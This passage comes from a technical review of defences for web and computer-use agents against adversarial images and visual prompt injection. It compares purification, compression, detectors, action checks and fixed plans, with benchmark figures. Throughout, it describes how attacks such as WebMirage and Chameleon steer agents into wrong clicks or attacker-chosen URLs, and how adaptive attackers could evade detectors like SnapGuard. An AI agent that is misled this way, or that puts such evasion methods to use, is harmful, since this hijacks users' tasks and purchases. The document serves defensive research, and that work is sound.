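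The clearest evidence that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are optimised with knowledge of the defence, comes from work on written instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises testing defences on a fixed list of old attacks, and reports breaking 12 well-known defences fully or substantially with attacks designed for each. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, rewrote the text on web pages in response to feedback from the defence. Their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for computer-use agents and 11 for browser agents. These results don't carry over directly to pixel changes, but they show that a defence that stops old attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it.

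### Purifying the image with a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove adversarial changes from an image before the model processes it. In AgenticPure (November 2026), Lin and colleagues tested diffusion-based purifiers on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent's two tasks were to pick the requested product from five on a 960 × 540 shop page and to answer questions about text in photographs from the TextVQA collection.

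Their main example is DC-4, a version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer that needs only four denoising steps. It works as follows:

1. Cut the image into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, the size that the diffusion model handles.
2. Add random noise to each tile, with more noise in the 15% of the image to which the agent's visual encoder responds most strongly.
3. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise. It fills in the lost detail with what it has learned to expect from ordinary photographs.
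4. Blend the tiles back together and give the result to the agent.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the agent's answers, for example by majority vote. Each repetition is called a draw.

If x is the picture, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and n is random noise, step 2 produces

√a · x + √(1 − a) · n.

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. DC-4 uses a noise level of 0.2 for most of the page, which makes a about 0.66 on this diffusion model's usual schedule. Relative to the picture, the noise is then typically about 90 pixel levels, while the strongest attack in the test could change a pixel by at most 64. The noise hides the fine detail of the perturbation, but large shapes in the photo remain and guide the reconstruction.

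Smooth, blotchy perturbations also mostly survived DC-4. About 91% of their energy typically remained in the photo, yet the agent still chose correctly on most pages. Apparently, a purifier only has to disturb the pattern enough that the model stops responding to it, even if the original picture isn't restored.

#### Why shrinking the image is so costly

Earlier purifiers shrink the whole image to 256 × 256 pixels instead of cutting it into tiles. This is tolerable for naming the main object in a photograph, but a letter 16 pixels high in an image 1,024 pixels wide becomes four pixels high. Without any attack, shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 percentage points. On the shop pages, where the task depends on larger product photos, accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

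At the original resolution, DC-4 lowered scores by 4.0 points on the text questions and 3.0 on the shop pages. In a second test with 1,000 new text questions, it lowered scores by 41.5 points with shrinking and 5.9 without.

The loss on text was only 4.0 points with a majority vote over 20 draws, but individual draws lost 10.8 points on average. Each draw took 1.41 seconds on a text image, so 20 draws in sequence would take about 28 seconds, plus the time for the agent to answer 20 times. The shop task needed only four draws of about a second each. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot has three times as many tiles as the shop page, so four draws might take around 13 seconds on the same hardware. That delay may be acceptable before a purchase, but not before every click.

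Purifying only the unimportant parts of the image doesn't help. Purifying just the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. Attackers benefit from perturbing the same areas. Perturbing only the strokes of letters changed the answer on 25 of 50 text images, while perturbing an equal area elsewhere did so on one of 21.

#### Results against an attacker who doesn't know the defence

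On the shop pages, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, using web-hardened perturbations, which are trained to survive a website's processing. DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 attacked pages. Lin and colleagues compared it with three simple transformations (JPEG at quality 60, fewer colour levels, and mild random noise), set so that none reduced clean accuracy more than DC-4 did. The best of the three kept 40.0%.

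Heavier compression narrowed the gap but lowered clean performance more. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% and lost 7.5 points on clean inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-4 kept 78.3% and the simple transformations kept at most 28.3%, so DC-4's advantage isn't specific to one model.

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of attack. Ordinary JPEG and blur kept at least 95% accuracy on the same pages against PRAC at 8/255, but the same settings kept about 30% against the web-hardened perturbations. A tester who used only PRAC at 8/255 would have concluded that diffusion purification was unnecessary.

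Some purifiers try to estimate how much noise each image needs. One of these, SSNI, set an average level of 0.048 on attacked pages, which adds noise of only about 20 pixel levels. Accuracy on those pages was 56.7% with SSNI and 75.0% with a fixed level of 0.175, and both reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount. SSNI doesn't add more noise for smooth perturbations because it can't distinguish them from ordinary image content. The extra noise that DC-4 adds to selected areas made no clear difference, as a single well-chosen level for the whole page did nearly as well.

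#### Results against an attacker who knows the defence

For the adaptive test, the attacker computed the perturbation through the purifier, averaging over random noise at each round. The table gives accuracy on the same 60 shop pages. DC-4's figure in the third column differs slightly from the 85.0% above because that column covers a larger set of perturbations.

| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows it |
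|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the selected areas | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion at a fixed level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, typical size 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

DC-4 lost 30 points but still did far better than JPEG. The version with more noise lost only about 8 points, though it lowered clean accuracy by a further 2.3 points. It looks like the best trade-off in the table, but the test used 60 pages, so its true accuracy under the adaptive attack could be anywhere from about 71% to 90%.

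Even these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of rounds on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell by another 15 points. DC-4's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but this check may have missed the kind of perturbation that hurts DC-4 most, because its accuracy on those 20 pages was 97.5% before the extra rounds, compared with 57.5% on all 60 pages in the main test. Lin and colleagues didn't run the check on the version with more noise.

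AgenticPure also tests only single decisions about products and text. It doesn't measure whether a model can still give accurate click coordinates from a purified screenshot, or whether purification stops an attack such as MissClick. Purification may degrade icons and small buttons as it does text, since the diffusion model was trained on photographs.

### Cheaper changes to the input

Han and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blur and random noise as defences against WebMirage, an attack that makes a web agent click the attacker's item. They applied each defence to every product image on the page. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the attack success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, slight blur reduced it to 82.5%, and random noise of up to 8/255 reduced it to 81.4%.

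Doubling the noise to 16/255 lowered the ASR to 45.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, to 58.5%. The true loss in accuracy may be a little smaller, because the test included only tasks that the agent had already solved.

Noise worked much better against Chameleon, which makes the agent open a web address chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a site adds noise of up to 8/255 to every uploaded image. On the social network RedNote, the ASR fell from 26.42% to 1.09% with an OS-Atlas agent and from 60.75% to 11.84% with a LLaVA-1.5 agent. Chameleon may be more fragile because it has to make the agent output a whole address exactly, while WebMirage mainly has to change an item's label.

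The noise visibly spoiled the photographs, though, and the published results don't show how it affected the agent's ordinary work. Neither study trained its attack to withstand the noise. An attacker can average over random noise just as over compression settings, so the low rates for Chameleon could rise considerably.

Another defence makes the agent's answers harder to predict. Han and colleagues replaced short element labels, such as "A" or "3", with random six-character codes, such as D7F3C9, at every step. On 630 shopping tasks, WebMirage's average success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents' accuracy on clean pages also fell, from 100% to 15.9%.

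Most of that apparent protection comes from the agents' inability to use the codes. With MiniCPM-o, clean accuracy was 5.3% and the attack success rate was 5.5%, so the attack succeeded about as often as the agent did on clean inputs. Training a model to copy random codes could recover the lost accuracy, but it might also make the attack effective again.

### Training the model to resist attacks

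Adversarial training uses altered images as training examples to teach the model to answer correctly despite the changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as more robust than processing the input but more expensive. In Malik's tests of general VLMs, replacing the visual encoder with one trained on a large scale to resist attacks worked better than lightly retraining an ordinary encoder. Further adversarial training of the full model helped even more.

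Robotics offers an example of how to retrain only the encoder. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) starts from a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. If f is the original encoder, f′ the new one, x a clean image and δ the adversarial change, the training has two goals:

- f′(x + δ) should be close to f(x), so that the altered image produces nearly the same features as the clean one.
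- f′(x) should also be close to f(x), so that the new encoder still works with the rest of the model.

The same method could in principle produce a more robust encoder for screenshots, but none of the studies discussed here tests adversarial training on a GUI grounding model. It is especially hard to guess how much accuracy the model would lose on unaltered screenshots. An encoder trained to ignore small pixel changes might also ignore the small differences between two letters or two icons.

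A proper test would measure accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 before and after training, then compute new MissClick attacks on the retrained model. Reusing the old attack images would test only whether they transfer to it.

### Detecting altered screens

A detector checks whether the agent should trust a screenshot, without changing the screenshot. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 text and image detectors on several attacks. Its image data includes 2,022 malicious examples and 948 clean ones.

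The best single image detector was a prompt asking GPT-4o whether the image was malicious. It caught between 75% and 94% of screenshots with visible attacks, such as pop-ups and planted posts, and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of clean screenshots. But it caught none of the 500 screenshots altered by WebInject, whose perturbation is too faint to see easily.

When all five image detectors were combined, so that any one of them could raise the alarm, they flagged 12.8% of the WebInject screenshots and 16.8% of clean ones. An alarm was therefore no evidence of this attack. The combination was more useful on individual altered product photos, where it caught 28.9% with false alarms on 4.4% of clean photos.

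Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, propose a much faster detector that needs no VLM. It combines two checks. The first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. If g is the size of the brightness change at a pixel, the score is

average of g² − (average of g)²,

which is the variance of g. A low score means a screen with unusually little local variety, which Du and colleagues associate with malicious content. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images would fall below it. The second check runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with its near-white areas inverted, which can reveal pale text on a white background. It then looks for phrases that ask for a click or a password, or that try to override the user's task.

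SnapGuard caught 53% of WebInject screenshots, while GPT-4o caught none. For most types of visible attack, it caught 70% to 82%. It took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.50 for GPT-4o. But it flagged only 13% of screenshots containing an altered product photo, about the same as its 14% false-alarm rate on clean ones. When it received the photo alone, it caught 75%. A tester should therefore check whether a deployed agent would send the detector the full screenshot or just the photo.

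A false-alarm rate of 14% is also high for an agent that looks at many screens. If the alarms are independent, a task with ten clean screenshots has a 78% chance of at least one interruption. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for text. Their combined text detector wrongly flags 2.5% of comments, so a page with about seven comments has a 15.5% chance of a false alarm.

Neither study optimises an image attack against its detectors. Du and colleagues added random noise to the screenshots and found that detection still worked well, but random noise isn't designed to evade a detector. An attacker could add SnapGuard's published score to the loss and try to keep that score in the normal range. WAInjectBench tested evasion only with text. When the researchers rewrote planted posts without explicit instructions, the detection rate of PromptArmor, a detector based on GPT-4o, fell from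 70% to 36%.

### Warnings and checks on the action

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the agent's instructions, but it does little against pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues told the agent to follow the user and ignore malicious instructions on the screen, and Chameleon's attack success rate on RedNote fell only from 60.75% to 60.21%. As with text filters, the pixel changes contain no written instruction to catch.

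Warnings help somewhat more when the deception is visible. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on deceptive interface elements such as forged system alerts. A prompt that put safety first lowered the attack success rate, but some attacks still succeeded.

A second model can also check the proposed action against the user's request. For Chameleon, this reduced the attack success rate on a music site from 43.75% to 36.42%, stopping only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is disappointing because opening an unrelated website should be fairly easy to recognise as wrong. The check also blocked some legitimate actions and required another model call at every step.

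WebMirage is harder to catch in this way, because its action is an ordinary click on a product. Han and colleagues tested three existing defences:

- WebSentinel looks for planted instructions in the page's text. The ASR fell from 91.9% to 86.5%.
- Consistency Check compares separate captions of the images with the agent's own interpretation. The ASR fell to 90.5%, at a clean cost of 7.5 points.
- WebGuard judges whether an action is risky. It had no effect, presumably because clicking a product isn't risky in itself.

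The failure of these systems shows that a check needs information about which product or button the user wanted. It doesn't rule out checking actions as a defence, because the systems were built for other attacks.

#### An independent look at the click target

An agent that checks a crop of its own click target may misread the button a second time. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small separate model for the check. Before each click, it crops the screenshot around the target and compares the crop with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. It makes a similar comparison for the agent's written reasoning, and either comparison can block the click.

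This defence was tested on 260 screenshots from professional software, each with one correct click and three simulated misclicks. The best version blocked 87.4% of the misclicks and wrongly blocked 11.2% of the correct clicks. It took about 14 milliseconds per click, far less time than purification or another call to a large model would take.

The misclicks in this test did not come from adversarial perturbations, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker can fool the checking model. The written reasoning may not help much, since a misled agent can still generate a description of the action the user asked for. A button's appearance also doesn't always show whether clicking it is dangerous. In 20 cases with neutral buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm", the image comparison caught none of the dangerous clicks.

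The fresh-screenshot check from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* adds less than 0.1 seconds. It caused no false stops in 30 ordinary trials, but it almost never caught an invisible element placed over a button.

### Limiting what a wrong click can do

The remaining defences limit the harm an agent can do when the model misreads the screen. Confirmation requires the user to approve consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages. Restricted permissions block some actions entirely. For example, the agent might use an account that can't install software or spend more than a set amount.

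Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user sees what the action will do. If a misled agent writes the request itself, it may ask for approval to buy the right kettle while the wrong one is in the basket. The confirmation screen should therefore take the product's name, price and seller from the shop's order data. Users may also start approving requests without reading them if the agent asks too often.

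Permission rules are hard to write for clicks. A rule can block a command called "delete file", but a command to click at (450, 320) doesn't show what the click will do. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that tackles part of this problem with a list of trusted websites and email contacts, which the user sets up once. Such a list could stop Chameleon from sending the agent to an unknown address, but it wouldn't stop WebMirage from making the agent choose the wrong product on a trusted shop's website.

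*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) restricts the agent more tightly. One model writes the full plan before anything on the screen can influence it, including alternatives for situations such as an unexpected cookie banner. A second model reads the screen and supplies coordinates or answers yes-or-no questions, but it can't add steps to the plan. An attack like AgentHijack, which makes the agent run an unrelated command, would have no way to add that command to the plan.

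With this protection, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld desktop tasks. The protection also doesn't guarantee that each click lands in the right place. Foerster and colleagues showed that fake buttons and adversarial pixels can mislead the screen-reading model into following the wrong branch of a valid plan. Checking the model's answer against the page's code, or asking another model, provides no guarantee either.

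Tests of these limits need additional measurements. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting how much useful work the agent can still do, how often it asks for approval and how much delay the checks add, all measured against an attacker who knows the rules. For GUI agents, a tester should also count wrong actions that the rules allow, such as buying a similar but more expensive product.

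### Published results side by side

The rows below come from different agents and attacks, so they don't form a ranking. The table shows performance lost on clean inputs in percentage points of accuracy unless it gives another measure.

| Defence | Result under attack | Clean cost | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 purification | 85.0% accuracy against web-hardened images | 3.0 | Yes: 57.5% accuracy |
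| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% accuracy against the same images | 3.0 | Yes: 8.3% accuracy |
| JPEG, quality 75 | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 75.2% | 10.7 | No |
| Slight blur | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 82.5% | 0 | No |
| Noise up to 8/255 | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 81.4% | 9.8 | No |
| Noise up to 16/255 | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 45.7% | 41.5 | No |
| Noise up to 8/255 on uploads | Chameleon ASR 60.75% → 11.84% (LLaVA), 26.42% → 1.09% (OS-Atlas) | Not reported | No |
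| Random element codes | WebMirage ASR 93.8% → 11.7% | 84.1 | No |
| Safety prompt | Chameleon ASR 60.75% → 60.21% | Not reported | No |
| Second model checks the action | Chameleon ASR 43.75% → 36.42% | Some correct actions blocked | No |
| WebSentinel | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 86.5% | 1.4 | No |
| Consistency Check | WebMirage ASR 91.9% → 90.5% | 7.5 | No |
| WebGuard | WebMirage ASR unchanged at 91.9% | 0 | No |
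| Combined image detectors | 12.8% of WebInject screenshots caught | 16.8% of clean screenshots flagged | No |
| SnapGuard | 53% of WebInject screenshots caught | 14% of clean screenshots flagged | No, random noise only |
| Separate check of the click target | 87.4% of simulated misclicks blocked | 11.2% of correct clicks blocked | No |
| Plan fixed in advance | Screen content can't add steps, but can mislead the choice of branch | At most 57% of leading models' performance kept | Yes: wrong branches remained possible |
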